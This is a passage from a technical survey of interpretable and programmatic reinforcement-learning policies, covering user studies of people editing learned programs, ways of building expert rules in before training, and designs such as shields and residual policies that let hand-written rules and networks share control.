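The robot now walks along a wall, puts a marker in the corner, turns, and does the same for the other three sides. The edit raised the score on the normal grid used in the experiment, as the participant was asked to do, but it fixes each walk at nine steps, so on a larger grid the robot would stop short of the corner. Writing `while frontIsClear` instead of `repeat 9` would have taken no extra edits and would have worked on a grid of any size. The unedited FourCorner programs, averaged over all five runs, scored 0.45 on both the normal grid and a 100 by 100 grid. Nobody tested the edited programs on the larger grid, where this one would probably have done badly.

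The averages also don't show how much people differed. With three edits, two people seem to have solved FourCorner while the third made no progress. If each corner is worth a quarter of a point, only scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 give their average of 0.75 and standard deviation of 0.35. All three had already worked on the same program with five edits, so these results probably overstate what someone could do with three edits on a first attempt.

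On Harvester, every participant's program scored 0.89 after five edits. The limit on edits is a likely reason no one scored higher. Trivedi and colleagues had written a short program with loops that solves the task completely, whereas the LEAPS program was a long list of single actions. Without the limit, a participant might have deleted the learned program and started again. The experiment had no group that wrote programs from scratch, so it can't show whether starting from the machine's program saved any effort.

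The bigger complication is the editing screen, which played an animation of the robot running the current program, showed its reward next to the original reward, and tracked the participant's best reward so far. Participants could test as many versions as they had time for, with no penalty for a bad edit.

They can't have been guessing blindly, though. Automatic search on Karel tasks can take tens of millions of program runs, while a person with half an hour could test perhaps a few dozen versions. But the animation may have guided their edits as much as the program text did. Nobody asked them to explain a program or predict what it would do, so the experiment shows that newcomers who get immediate feedback can improve short programs, but not how well they understood them.

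### Fifty people edit a teammate

A much larger experiment had less encouraging results. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) paired a person with a learned policy in a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can.

Learned partners can be rigid. In one kitchen, a person put an onion on the counter for the partner to pick up, which would have saved both of them a lot of walking. The partner, a neural network from earlier research, stood still for about 80% of the rest of the game, and the team scored 0. When the person instead adapted to the network's way of working, the team scored 40. A partner that people could edit might be taught to pick up the onion.

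Paleja and colleagues trained their partner as a decision tree. The tree tested yes-or-no facts about the kitchen, such as what each cook was holding, and its leaves gave probabilities for actions like "get an onion". They trained a tree with 256 leaves because large trees learn more easily, then removed the branches that no state could reach. This left two leaves for one kitchen and three for the other.

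They divided 50 people at random into five groups of ten:

| Group | Partner | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Tree | The participant changed the tree and saw the result |
| Retrain | Tree | The computer retrained the tree for five minutes on the participant's play, then displayed it |
| View | Fixed tree | The participant saw the tree |
| Hidden | Same fixed tree | The participant saw nothing |
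| Network | Fixed neural network | The participant saw nothing |

Participants in the Edit group could change tests, actions and probabilities, and grow the tree up to 16 leaves. They had as much time as they wanted. Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens and knew the aim was to score as high as possible in the fourth round.

In the first kitchen, Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to pass things across. In the second, Optional Collaboration, each cook can work alone, but a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns 50 points instead of 30. Passing ingredients across the counter helps the cooks make the mixed soup.

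The trees initially performed much worse than the networks. In simulated games with their training partners, the tree averaged 315 points to the network's 403 in Forced Coordination, and 171 to the network's 295 in Optional Collaboration. Comparing the Edit group with the Network group therefore partly compares a weaker partner with a stronger one. The fairest test of editing is to compare the Edit and View groups, and the fairest test of seeing the program is to compare the View and Hidden groups.

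In Forced Coordination, the Network group's best scores were significantly higher than those of all four tree groups. No group improved reliably from the first round to the fourth. The Edit group's scores fell after the first round and later recovered, and by the third and fourth rounds several members had beaten the Network group's best. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the dip resembles the early friction in new human teams. A simpler explanation is that people made a working program worse by changing it after playing with it once.

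In Optional Collaboration, editing helped. The Edit and Retrain groups both improved significantly over the four rounds, and in the final round the Edit group scored significantly higher than the View group. The Network group beat the other three tree groups, but its lead over the Edit group was not statistically significant. With ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

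Just seeing the tree made no measurable difference to scores. This result is fairly clean because the View and Hidden groups had exactly the same partner, but it may not apply to larger programs. A player can probably work out what a two-leaf tree does by watching it cook, so a diagram adds little. Participants who saw the tree but couldn't change it also could use what they learned only to adapt their own play.

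In Optional Collaboration, a simple scripted strategy for cooperating scored far higher than any group in the experiment, and higher than the fully trained network. Before the experiment, Paleja and colleagues had programmed two cooks to share ingredients, and the pair scored 408. Two scripted cooks working separately scored 306. The comparison is a little unfair to teams that included a person, because the scripts controlled both cooks, but the fully trained network scored only 295 in simulation.

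In Optional Collaboration, participants who were already familiar with decision trees improved more over the four rounds and scored higher in the last one. Ratings of the editing screen's usability averaged 58.25 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27.61. Some participants rated it above 75, which Paleja and colleagues count as good, and others below 35, which they count as poor. Most of the participants were engineering students, so other people might find the screen even harder to use.

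Editing did affect how people felt about their partner. In Optional Collaboration, the Edit group found working with the tree smoother than the Retrain and Hidden groups did. It also rated its partner about as favourably as the Network group rated the network. People may like a partner they can change even if it isn't the best one available.

### Doctors edit a risk model

Medicine offers an example of specialists editing a learned model in their own field. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a tool for editing *generalized additive models*. These models make predictions instead of choosing actions, so they are not policies, but people can read and change them in a similar way. The model learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

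```
risk score = base + f1(temperature) + f2(breathing rate) + f3(age) + ...
```

An editor sees each curve as a graph and can drag or smooth part of it with the mouse. Changing the temperature curve changes a patient's score by the amount the curve moved at that patient's temperature. Scores don't change for patients at temperatures where the curve stayed the same. Edits to a policy can have wider effects, because a different action now can lead to different states later.

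A physician on the team edited a model that predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model had learned from the records of 26,564 children. Its temperature curve was sensible overall, with higher risk for children who were very hot or very cold, but it had some odd bumps:

- Risk peaked at about 96°F, although there is no medical reason for 96°F to be worse than 95°F. The physician replaced the peak with a straight line.
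- Risk dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine brought the fever down before they treated sepsis. The physician flattened the dip so that these children would not look healthier than they were.
- Between 104 and 105.5°F the curve had several small dips. The physician had the tool adjust it so that risk never falls as temperature rises.

The physician, thinking of a child who might miss treatment by landing in one of the dips, said, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

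GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy after every edit, either for all patients or for a chosen group, such as women. It also shows what the affected patients have in common, since an edit aimed at the very old, for example, will affect more women than men. Users can undo any edit or attach a note explaining it, and they must confirm every change before saving the model.

This feedback can be misleading. Earlier researchers had found a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma, probably because doctors treated those patients sooner and more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might turn away people who need care. Raising the predicted risk for asthma would make the model safer for that purpose, but an editor who kept only changes that improved the score might reject this one, because it could lower the model's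 accuracy on the old records, where patients with asthma did survive more often.

Wang and colleagues also had seven data scientists from finance, healthcare and media try the tool. The data scientists found it easy to use and said it suited the way they work. These results and the physician's edits show that specialists can find and change patterns they disagree with, but not that patients do better with the edited model.

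### Why the results differ

Feedback is probably the largest difference between the Karel and Overcooked experiments. Karel participants got a score for every version they tried and could throw away the failures. Overcooked participants had only three chances to edit before the final round in each kitchen, and each round's score also depended on how well they had played themselves. A bad edit wasted a whole round, which would explain the early drop in Forced Coordination. Paleja and colleagues suggest letting people simulate an edited tree before they play with it.

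Better feedback would raise scores, but it would also make it harder to tell understanding from trial and error. To separate the two, researchers could ask participants to predict what a program will do before they edit it, and hide the reward from half of them, which none of these experiments did.

A program can be too large to understand or too small to have much to correct. VIPER's 769-node tree for Pong was too large. The Overcooked trees had only two or three leaves, so there was hardly anything to correct, and participants who wanted a better partner had to invent new branches. The Karel programs were in between. The FourCorner program already placed a marker and turned, but it lacked a loop to do this at every corner.

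A poor program leaves more room for improvement, and FourCorner, which had the lowest starting score, gained the most. In Overcooked, editing helped in the kitchen where the tree was weak but not in the one where it already played reasonably well, perhaps because changing a working program is more likely to do harm. But a weak program also needs more improvement before it is worth using. The Overcooked tree would have needed 28% more points to match the network in Forced Coordination and 72% more in Optional Collaboration.

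Finally, the editors had different skills. The Karel participants could program, and the sepsis editor was a physician who could interpret clinical values such as a fever of 103°F. Overcooked participants varied more in their familiarity with decision trees, and those who knew them well benefited more from the experiment. Paleja and colleagues suggest that people unfamiliar with decision trees may find it easier to describe a change in ordinary language than to edit a tree.

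## How can expert knowledge be built in before learning begins?

An expert can correct a finished program, but can also contribute before learning begins by choosing the program's vocabulary, outlining its shape, writing everything except a few decisions, or supplying a complete set of starting rules. Each option specifies more of the behaviour than the one before. Learning can change any of the starting rules, but it can't add to the vocabulary or alter the parts of a program that the expert has fixed.

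### Choosing the language and the inputs

The designer of a DSL decides what its programs can express and observe. In Karel's language, for example, neither a person nor a search can write a program that keeps a running count, and a program gets information about the grid only through five yes-or-no perceptions, such as `frontIsClear`.

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) found that sparse observations explain much of what Karel programs do well. A neural network that sees the whole grid can learn to climb a small staircase, but it scores 0 on a 100 by 100 grid, where the LEAPS programs still score 1.00. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the same kind of sparse observations as the programs, along with its own previous action. It scored 1.00 at both sizes on the staircase and on three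 other tasks, including TopOff and FourCorner, which LEAPS had not fully solved. It fell short only on Harvester, where it scored 0.59 on the small grid and 0.04 on the large one.

Whoever chose Karel's perceptions supplied a good part of the solution before learning began, because a robot that senses only its immediate surroundings can't learn to rely on the size of the grid. This kind of expert knowledge is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in any line of the finished program.

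### Outlining the program

A *sketch* is a partly written program whose gaps the synthesiser fills. Verma and colleagues used one to produce their racing-car programs. They started from a standard tool of control engineering, the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which keeps a reading such as engine speed near a target. With the notation tidied up, their sketch is a small grammar:

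```
controller  C :=  c1*P + c2*I + c3*D
condition   B :=  c0 + c1*sensor_1 + ... + ck*sensor_k > 0
                  | B and B | B or B
program     E :=  C | if B then E else E
```

P is the gap between the target and the latest reading, I is the sum of the last five gaps, and D is the previous reading minus the latest one. The expert has decided that the car will switch between PID controllers. The search finds how many controllers to use, when to switch, which sensor each one follows, and the value of every `c`.

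For the accelerator on a track called Aalborg, the search settled on 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79. Suppose the target engine speed is 0.44 and the last five readings rose steadily from 0.37 to 0.41. The command is then:

```
3.97 * 0.03  +  0.01 * 0.25  +  48.79 * (0.40 - 0.41)  =  -0.37
```

The result is negative because the speed is rising fast enough to overshoot the target, so the car eases off even though the engine is still below it. The search found these numbers, but the ability to ease off early was built in beforehand.

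The search copies a neural oracle and works as follows:

1. Drive a lap with the oracle and record the sensor readings and actions.
2. List program templates that fit the sketch, shortest first, with their numbers left blank.
3. Fill in the numbers that bring each program's actions closest to the oracle's. Verma and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which values to try next.
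4. Race the best imitators and start from the one with the highest reward.
5. Drive a lap with that program and add the oracle's answers to the data, as in DAgger.
6. Try programs with a similar structure, keep the closest imitator, and return to step 5 until the reward stops rising.

Verma and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. A dash means that twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race.

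| Driver | Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network (the oracle) | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program, full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without `if` | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program without an oracle | 2:07.09 | – |
| Program without a sketch | – | – |

Without the sketch, the search found nothing usable on either track, whereas the `if` statements saved 0.04 seconds a lap on the easier track and about six seconds on Aalborg. Most of the benefit therefore came from the expert's decision to use PID control. The drawback was that the program was slower than the network, taking 13% longer on the easier track and 45% longer on Aalborg.

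The programs then completed four new tracks, while the network crashed on all of them. Verma and colleagues credited a well-designed sketch with making policies easier to transfer. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs' slower driving made sharp turns easier, and they retrained networks with a reward that gave half as much weight to speed. Of the 13 networks that learned the first track, about three quarters finished one of the new tracks and 69% finished the other. All four networks that learned Aalborg finished both of its test tracks. Slow driving thus explains much of the difference, though 17 of 30 attempts to train a network on the first track never produced one that could complete it.

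More recent systems keep this division between structure and numbers. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) searches over the structure of a scheduling program and, within that search, over the numbers in the program's conditions. *InterPReT* (2026) takes the structure from instructions by people without technical training and the numbers from their demonstrations. A language model can also write the sketch, as in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026), where a coding agent leaves one gap and a conventional search fills it.

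### Learning the outline from a weak player

Writing a sketch takes someone who knows what a good solution looks like. In *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?*, Medeiros, Aleixo and Lelis (2022) instead got sketches from recordings of other players, including very bad ones.

One of the test games was Can't Stop. A player rolls four dice, moves markers up numbered columns, and then either stops to secure the progress or rolls again and risks losing everything gained that turn. A good program for this decision needs a structure that scores each marker, adds up the scores and stops when the total is high enough.

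Medeiros and colleagues searched in two stages. Both used simulated annealing, a form of hill climbing that sometimes accepts a worse program, especially early on. For the first hour, the computer looked for programs that reproduced the recorded player's results. It tested each improved imitation against a strong hand-written opponent and kept the one that won most often. That program became the starting point for a second search, which scored programs only on winning. The second search could replace any part of the program, so Medeiros and colleagues call the starting point a "soft sketch".

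One set of recordings came from a player that chose its moves at random and won about 2.8% of its matches against the hand-written opponent. Recordings of just three matches were enough to help. A random player stops about half the time, so the recordings show markers becoming permanent, and a program can reproduce that only if it contains a working rule for stopping. The second search then improved the rule and kept most of its structure. Of the methods tried, only simulated annealing with a learned sketch produced programs that beat the opponent in more than half their matches.

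Sketches were worse when the computer compared two players by counting matching actions instead of comparing the final boards. A good Can't Stop player rolls again in most situations, so a program that never stops matches nearly all of that player's actions but still plays terribly.

The method also worked on the strategy game MicroRTS. One of the recorded players lost every match to COAC, the winner of the latest MicroRTS competition. Yet searches that started from sketches of that player's play produced programs that beat COAC almost every time. Without a sketch, no search produced a program that beat COAC on the two largest maps.

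### Leaving a few choices open

An expert who knows most of the solution can write the program and mark the decisions that learning should settle. In the late 1990s, Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, tried this on a simulated robot that had to cross a maze of hallways with obstacles in them. One part of their program looked roughly like this:

```
def go_along_hallway(direction):
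    while not at_intersection() and not at_end_of_hallway():
        if obstacle_ahead(direction):
            CHOOSE  back_off(direction)  or  follow_wall(direction)
        else:
            move(direction)
```

(The code is a simplified illustration. The full program had two ways of backing off and two ways of following a wall.) Another part chose a direction at each intersection. Parr and Russell called such a program a *hierarchical abstract machine* because its parts can call one another as subroutines.

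The robot learns only at the points marked `CHOOSE`. For each one, it keeps an estimate Q of the future reward from each option, and it updates the estimate when it reaches the next choice:

```
Q(s, m, a)  ←  Q(s, m, a) + rate * [ r + β*V(s', m') − Q(s, m, a) ]
```

Here s is the robot's position at the previous choice, m is its place in the program, a is the option it took, and r is the reward collected since then. V(s', m') is the estimated value of the best option at the new choice. The factor β makes later rewards count for less. Each step multiplies it by 0.999, so after 20 steps it is about 0.98.

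The maze had about 3,600 states, and an ordinary learner has to work out an action for each one. Such a learner needed 9,000,000 steps to reach the level that the robot with the partial program reached after 270,000. Even after 20,000,000 steps, it did not perform as well as that robot eventually did. Parr and Russell point out that this speed-up reflects the knowledge they put in.

They also proved that, under standard conditions on how the robot explores, its choices converge on the best policy that the partial program allows. A better policy may exist outside the program. For example, `follow_wall` was so simple that obstacles curving back towards the robot could trap it. The robot could learn to use `back_off` instead, but only because the expert had included it as an option, which training could not have done.

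### Turning rules into starting weights

An expert can write a complete set of rules and let training revise all of them, so that the learner is not bound to what the expert wrote. But training works by small adjustments, and a rule that is either true or false cannot be adjusted slightly. Towell and Shavlik's *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994) solved this problem with KBANN, a method that translates the rules into the weights of a neural network.

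Each rule becomes one unit of the network. The unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold called the bias, and passes the result through the *sigmoid* function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The translation sets the numbers as follows, where ω is usually 4:

```
condition that must be true:    weight  ω
condition that must be false:   weight −ω
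rule needing P true conditions: bias (P − 1/2)*ω
rule needing any one condition: bias ω/2
```

For the rule "A if B, C and D are true and E is false", P is 3, so the bias is 10. When the rule applies, the unit receives 12 and outputs σ(12 − 10) = 0.88. If D is false, the input drops to 8 and the output to σ(8 − 10) = 0.12. The output is also 0.12 if E is true. The untrained unit therefore behaves much like the rule, and training can adjust it gradually. KBANN also adds connections with near-zero weights from inputs the expert never mentioned, in case they matter.

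Towell and Shavlik used KBANN for classification rather than control. One task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that come just before genes. The rules they took from the biological literature were so strict that they failed to recognise any of the 53 promoters in the data. Networks that started from these rules still had error rates about 20 percentage points lower than ordinary networks when there were few training examples, and about four points lower with the largest training set.

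A network whose outputs start near 0 or 1 can be hard to correct. In ordinary training at the time, the size of a correction depended on a(1 − a), where a is the output. This factor is close to zero when a is near 0 or 1, so even a large error there hardly changed the network. Towell and Shavlik switched to cross-entropy, an error measure that removes the factor. For an output of 0.99 that should have been 0, this makes the correction more than a hundred times larger.

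Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to policies. Their ProLoNets (propositional logic nets) turn an expert's decision tree into a trainable one. Each test becomes a node with the output

```
D = σ( α * (w·x − c) )
```

where x is the list of inputs, w holds a weight for each input, c is the cutoff, and α sets how sharply the node switches. Consider the CartPole rule "if the cart is past 2.0 metres, push left". Position is the first of the four inputs, so w = [1, 0, 0, 0] and c = 2.0. D is then the probability of taking the branch that leads to "push left":

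| Cart position | Shallow slope (α = 1) | Steep slope (α = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 m | σ(−0.1) = 0.475 | σ(−5) = 0.007 |
| 2.1 m | σ(0.1) = 0.525 | σ(5) = 0.993 |

The steep node applies the expert's rule as intended. The shallow node's choice is close to random on both sides of the cutoff, and D is only 0.60 even at 2.4 metres, where an attempt ends. But the steep node is harder to train. At 1.0 metre its output is practically 0 and stays there after a small change to the cutoff, so experience at that position doesn't help find the right cutoff. The shallow node can learn from every position. Silva and Gombolay started with α = 1 and let training adjust it, so their networks initially followed the expert's rules quite loosely.

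A small tree also limits what training can achieve, so ProLoNets can grow. The program keeps a second copy of the tree with an extra layer of random tests. If a leaf is split between actions, say 50:50 between left and right, and the deeper copy has learned a test that separates the two cases, the program adds that test to the original tree.

Silva and Gombolay compared ProLoNets with two ordinary kinds of network and two other methods that use the same expert rules. LOKI first imitates the rules and then switches to reinforcement learning, while DJINN uses them only to decide how to connect the network. In a simplified version of the full strategy game StarCraft II, none of the alternatives won a game against the easiest computer opponent in 5,000 attempts. The ProLoNet won 14% of games before any training and 100% afterwards. Against the "hard" opponent, its win rate rose from 11% to 26%.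 Much of the difference is probably because an agent that wins occasionally can learn what led to the wins. However, Silva and Gombolay report that they found no ordinary network design that worked for this game, so those baselines may have been weak.

In another experiment, 15 people, mostly computer science students, wrote rules for two drones that track wildfires. The participants assembled decision trees from ready-made tests such as "Fire 1 is to my west". Scores were negative distances from the fires, so closer to zero is better. The median participant's tree scored −23 before training and −7.9 after. ProLoNets that started from random rules scored −87 before training and −52 after, so even with training they did worse than the median participant's untrained tree.

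### When the expert is wrong

Some of those participants may have made mistakes. One later described the strategy as moving the drone east when its target was to the west.

If an expert builds an error like that into a sketch or partial program, training can't remove it. Parr and Russell mention a simple machine that lets a robot move only right or down. If the goal is up and to the left, the robot will still converge on the best policy the machine allows, and a low reward will be the only sign that something is wrong.

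Mistakes in starting weights do less harm, though how much depends on the kind of mistake. Towell and Shavlik tested this by deliberately damaging their promoter rules. KBANN still beat an ordinary network when they added one irrelevant condition for every two real ones, and when they deleted up to 10% of the rules. Reversing conditions, so that "must be true" became "must be false", did the most harm, and KBANN fell behind when 30% were reversed. Training can shrink the weight of an irrelevant condition, but it has to change the sign of a reversed condition's weight. Towell and Shavlik advise experts to include anything that might be useful, but add that "it is better to say nothing than something that is absolutely false".

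Silva and Gombolay ran a similar test on ProLoNets by flipping the signs of some of the starting numbers. The table gives average cumulative reward in thousands, with the reported spread in brackets. Zerglings is a StarCraft II mini-game in which the player finds and kills enemies.

| Starting point | CartPole | Lunar lander | Zerglings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 449 (15) | 86 (33) | 8.9 (1.5) |
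| About 5% flipped | 426 (30) | 50 (22) | 5.1 (1.1) |
| About 10% flipped | 369 (28) | 45 (22) | 5.9 (1.2) |
| About 15% flipped | 424 (29) | 45 (22) | 4.1 (1.1) |
| Random rules | 401 (26) | 55 (19) | −1.3 (0.6) |

In the lunar lander game, flipping even 5% of the numbers eliminated the expert's benefit. In Zerglings, where random rules made no progress, damaged expert rules were still far better than none. CartPole is easy enough that the starting point made little difference. An expert's rough guess is therefore most valuable on tasks where a learner starting from scratch would rarely succeed.

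Even sound rules can make a learner less accurate once it has plenty of data. On a second DNA task, with the largest training set, KBANN's error rate was about two percentage points higher than an ordinary network's. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept KBANN from finding a quite different solution.

Training that can correct a bad expert rule can also discard a good one. Silva and Gombolay found that their policies kept moving away from the expert's rules throughout training. After enough updates, the node that began as "past 2.0 metres" might test a mixture of position, speed and angle against a different cutoff, so someone who opened the program to check the expert's rule would not find it.

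One remedy is to make the trained nodes simple again. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) uses the same kind of node and, after training, reduces each one to a hard test on the input with the largest weight. Dropping the other inputs can change the policy's behavior. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) instead adds a penalty during training that pushes each node to rely on only a few inputs. Either method can produce a readable test, but that test may differ from the one the expert wrote.

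To preserve the expert's own rules, training can charge for departing from them. Towell and Shavlik describe a penalty of this kind, where d is the distance a weight has moved from its starting value:

```
penalty = λ * (sum over all weights of  d² / (1 + d²))
```

Moving a weight by 1 adds half of λ to the penalty, and no weight can add more than λ. The penalty is therefore small for abandoning a few rules completely and large for shifting all of them a little, which suits an expert who is mostly right. The reported experiments did not use this penalty. *IRumAI* (2026), a system that plays Indian rummy, uses a temporary penalty. Its network first learns to imitate a scripted player, and the penalty then discourages it from straying too far from that behaviour. The penalty shrinks to zero over the first 500 training updates.

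## How can hand-written rules and learned components share control of one policy?

Even with a penalty, training can change an expert's rules. A designer can keep them exactly as written by running them as separate code alongside the network. The designer then has to decide how the two parts will share each decision. The usual choices are priority order, a shield, a residual policy and a gate.

Suppose a car follows another along a straight road. The policy sets the car's acceleration a, in metres per second squared, anywhere from −4 (hard braking) to +2. An expert has written a controller h that brakes at −3 when the gap to the car ahead is under 10 metres and otherwise accelerates at +1. The output of a trained neural network is f. With s for the state, the four designs are:

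```
priority order   a = h(s)   if gap < 10,             otherwise f(s)
shield           a = f(s)   if f(s) is in Safe(s),   otherwise a safe replacement
residual         a = h(s) + f(s)
gate             a = h(s)   if g(s) = 1,             otherwise f(s)
```

Safe(s) is the set of actions the shield allows, and the function g picks one of the two parts. The table shows the car's acceleration when the gap is 8 metres, assuming that braking at 1 or harder is safe at the cars' current speeds and that the shield's replacement is −3.

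| Design | Network outputs +1 | Network outputs −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | −3 | −3 |
| Shield | −3 | −2 |
| Residual | −2 | −5, which the car limits to −4 |
| Gate | −3 or +1, depending on g | −3 or −2, depending on g |

The learned component's proposal to brake at 2 would have been safe. The shield allows it, priority order discards it, and the residual policy adds it to the expert's braking.

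### Priority order

The Seaquest edit that sends the submarine to the surface is an override rule of this kind. The designer can guarantee which action the policy takes when the rule fires, but not that the action will be enough. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the one ahead has stopped, braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 20² / (2 × 3), or about 67 metres, so a rule that starts braking at 10 metres can't prevent the crash.

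What the network learns depends on whether the rule was running during training. If it was, the network's output had no effect at gaps under 10 metres, so the rewards contained no information about what it should do there. The network may also learn to drive fast right up to the 10-metre mark, because the rule will brake for it. Deleting the rule later puts the network in control at gaps where it was never trained. If the rule is added only after training, it can leave the car in situations that the network never reached during training, such as crawling along a fast road.

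### Shields

A shield has to work out in advance which actions could lead to trouble later. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how a computer can build one automatically:

1. Write the specification, for example "the tank must never overflow".
2. Write a simplified model of the environment. It lists everything that may happen next, but needn't give probabilities.
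3. Treat the two as a game. The environment may do anything the model allows, the controller picks an action, and the controller loses if it ever breaks the specification.
4. Find all the states from which the controller can avoid losing forever. An action is safe if it leads to one of these states whatever the environment does.

Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. An override rule such as "close the valve at 99 litres" would fail if the valve had only just opened. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because an open valve can add 6 litres in three seconds. The game for this small tank already has 602 states, though solving it took less than a second.

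Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the finished shield, which has the final decision over the network's actions, enforces the specification. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only when some course of events in the model would make a violation unavoidable.

Both proofs depend on the model being accurate. If the pipe could deliver 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, which might take the tank to 102. In the game, any event outside the model counts as a win for the controller.

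A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement also works on a policy that has already finished training. If replacement is used during training, the designer has to decide how to score the action that the learner proposed but the shield blocked. The designer can penalize the proposal so that the learner makes it less often, or assign it the reward that the replacement earned, in which case training doesn't discourage unsafe proposals. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions even if they were penalized.

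The experiments covered four kinds of task:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot visited coloured regions in a set order while avoiding walls, bombs and, in one version, a moving opponent. Only the robots without a shield broke the safety rules, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the larger grid, the only robot to find the best route was one that submitted three ranked actions at each step, with no punishment for unsafe ones. The shield took the first safe action on the list, so the robot could learn about several actions at once.
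- **A car driving around a block.** The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car never crashed.
- **Seaquest.** The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing without a diver while it had plenty of oxygen. The submarine obeyed both rules and scored about as well as without the shield.
- **The water tank.** Learners with and without a shield reached the best policy, but those with one got there much sooner.

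These were favourable conditions for a shield. The models of the grid worlds were exact, and in Seaquest the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and divers from the simulator while the network saw only the screen. Where nobody can write a reliable model, or where some risk is unavoidable, a shield needs a different basis. Current research is working on both problems. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) deals with guarantees about the probability of staying safe. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action.)

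### Residual policies

In a residual policy, the expert's controller proposes an action and the network learns a correction to add to it. Two teams published the idea in December 2018. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, point out that the training algorithm doesn't need access to the controller's internals because it treats the controller as part of the environment. The controller can therefore be any code, including a long chain of if-then rules. The actions must be numbers, because choices such as "left" and "right" can't be added together.

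The network's last layer starts at zero, so f(s) = 0 everywhere and the policy initially does exactly what the expert's controller does. Silver and colleagues tested this on six simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives approximate success rates for the five that had a hand-designed controller or planner.

| Task | Flaw in the controller | Controller alone | With a residual | Network from scratch |
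|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a target | Considers only a few coarse moves | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Push a slippery block | Expects more friction | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pick up a block and place it | Overshoots and oscillates | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0, with nearly ten times the data |
| Drag a block with a hook | Positions of block and hook are noisy | 0.15 | 0.8 | Fails |
| Drag odd objects over bumps | Expects a cube on a flat table | 0.55 | Just under 0.8 | Fails |

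On the hook tasks, the robot gets no reward until the object reaches the target, and a network trained from scratch never learns to touch the hook. An expert's controller succeeds 15% of the time, so a residual trained on top of it gets some reward to learn from.

Silver and colleagues also tested whether the controller was useful only because it led the robot to rewards. They trained an ordinary network and let the expert's controller take over at random moments during training. This usually helped, but less than learning a residual did. On the noisy hook task it barely helped, perhaps because the controller often dropped the hook.

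Starting f at zero doesn't protect the expert's controller for long. In several tasks the success rate fell early in training before it recovered. Silver and colleagues attribute the drop to the *critic*, a second network that estimates how much reward an action will lead to and so determines how f changes. An untrained critic's estimates are inaccurate, so the researchers trained the critic alone for a while before changing f, which reduced the drop but didn't remove it.

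In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) trained a real robot arm to lower a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-designed controller and the residual policy each succeeded in all 20 attempts. When the blocks could be twisted by 20 degrees, the controller succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts and the residual policy in 15. The network had learned to nudge the blocks into line, which is hard to program by hand. Training took about three hours.

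Johannink and colleagues also added a constant error to the robot's commands. In simulation, the hand-designed controller got much worse as the error grew, while the residual policy kept its performance because the network learned to subtract the error. This is useful when a robot has a faulty motor, but the network would also subtract an expert's deliberate caution if the reward didn't favour caution.

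To produce any action a* it likes, the network only needs to output

```
f(s) = a* − h(s)
```

In the car example, an output of +4 turns the expert's −3 into +1, and the car accelerates towards the one in front. The expert's line of code still runs at every step, but it no longer makes the car brake. With an unbounded residual, the expert's rule therefore guarantees nothing, because the network can override it even though the code looks as if the rule controls the car.

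A limit on the size of the correction, |f(s)| ≤ b, restores part of the guarantee. With b = 1, the car in the example always brakes at between 2 and 4 when the gap is under 10 metres, however training turns out. This doesn't guarantee a safe outcome, since braking at 2 may be too weak. The limit can also prevent training from fully correcting the expert's mistakes. At a gap of 12 metres, the hand-written controller accelerates at +1 even if the car ahead has stopped, and a correction of at most 1 can cancel the acceleration but can't make the car brake.

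Later work also adds residuals to learned policies. *Res-HIL* (2026) describes an earlier method, Policy Decorator, which refines large imitation-trained policies with bounded corrections. In *Res-HIL* itself, people intervene where the base policy fails, so the network doesn't have to discover every correction by trial and error. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), a human operator replaces h, and the network receives the operator's action as an input before adding its own.

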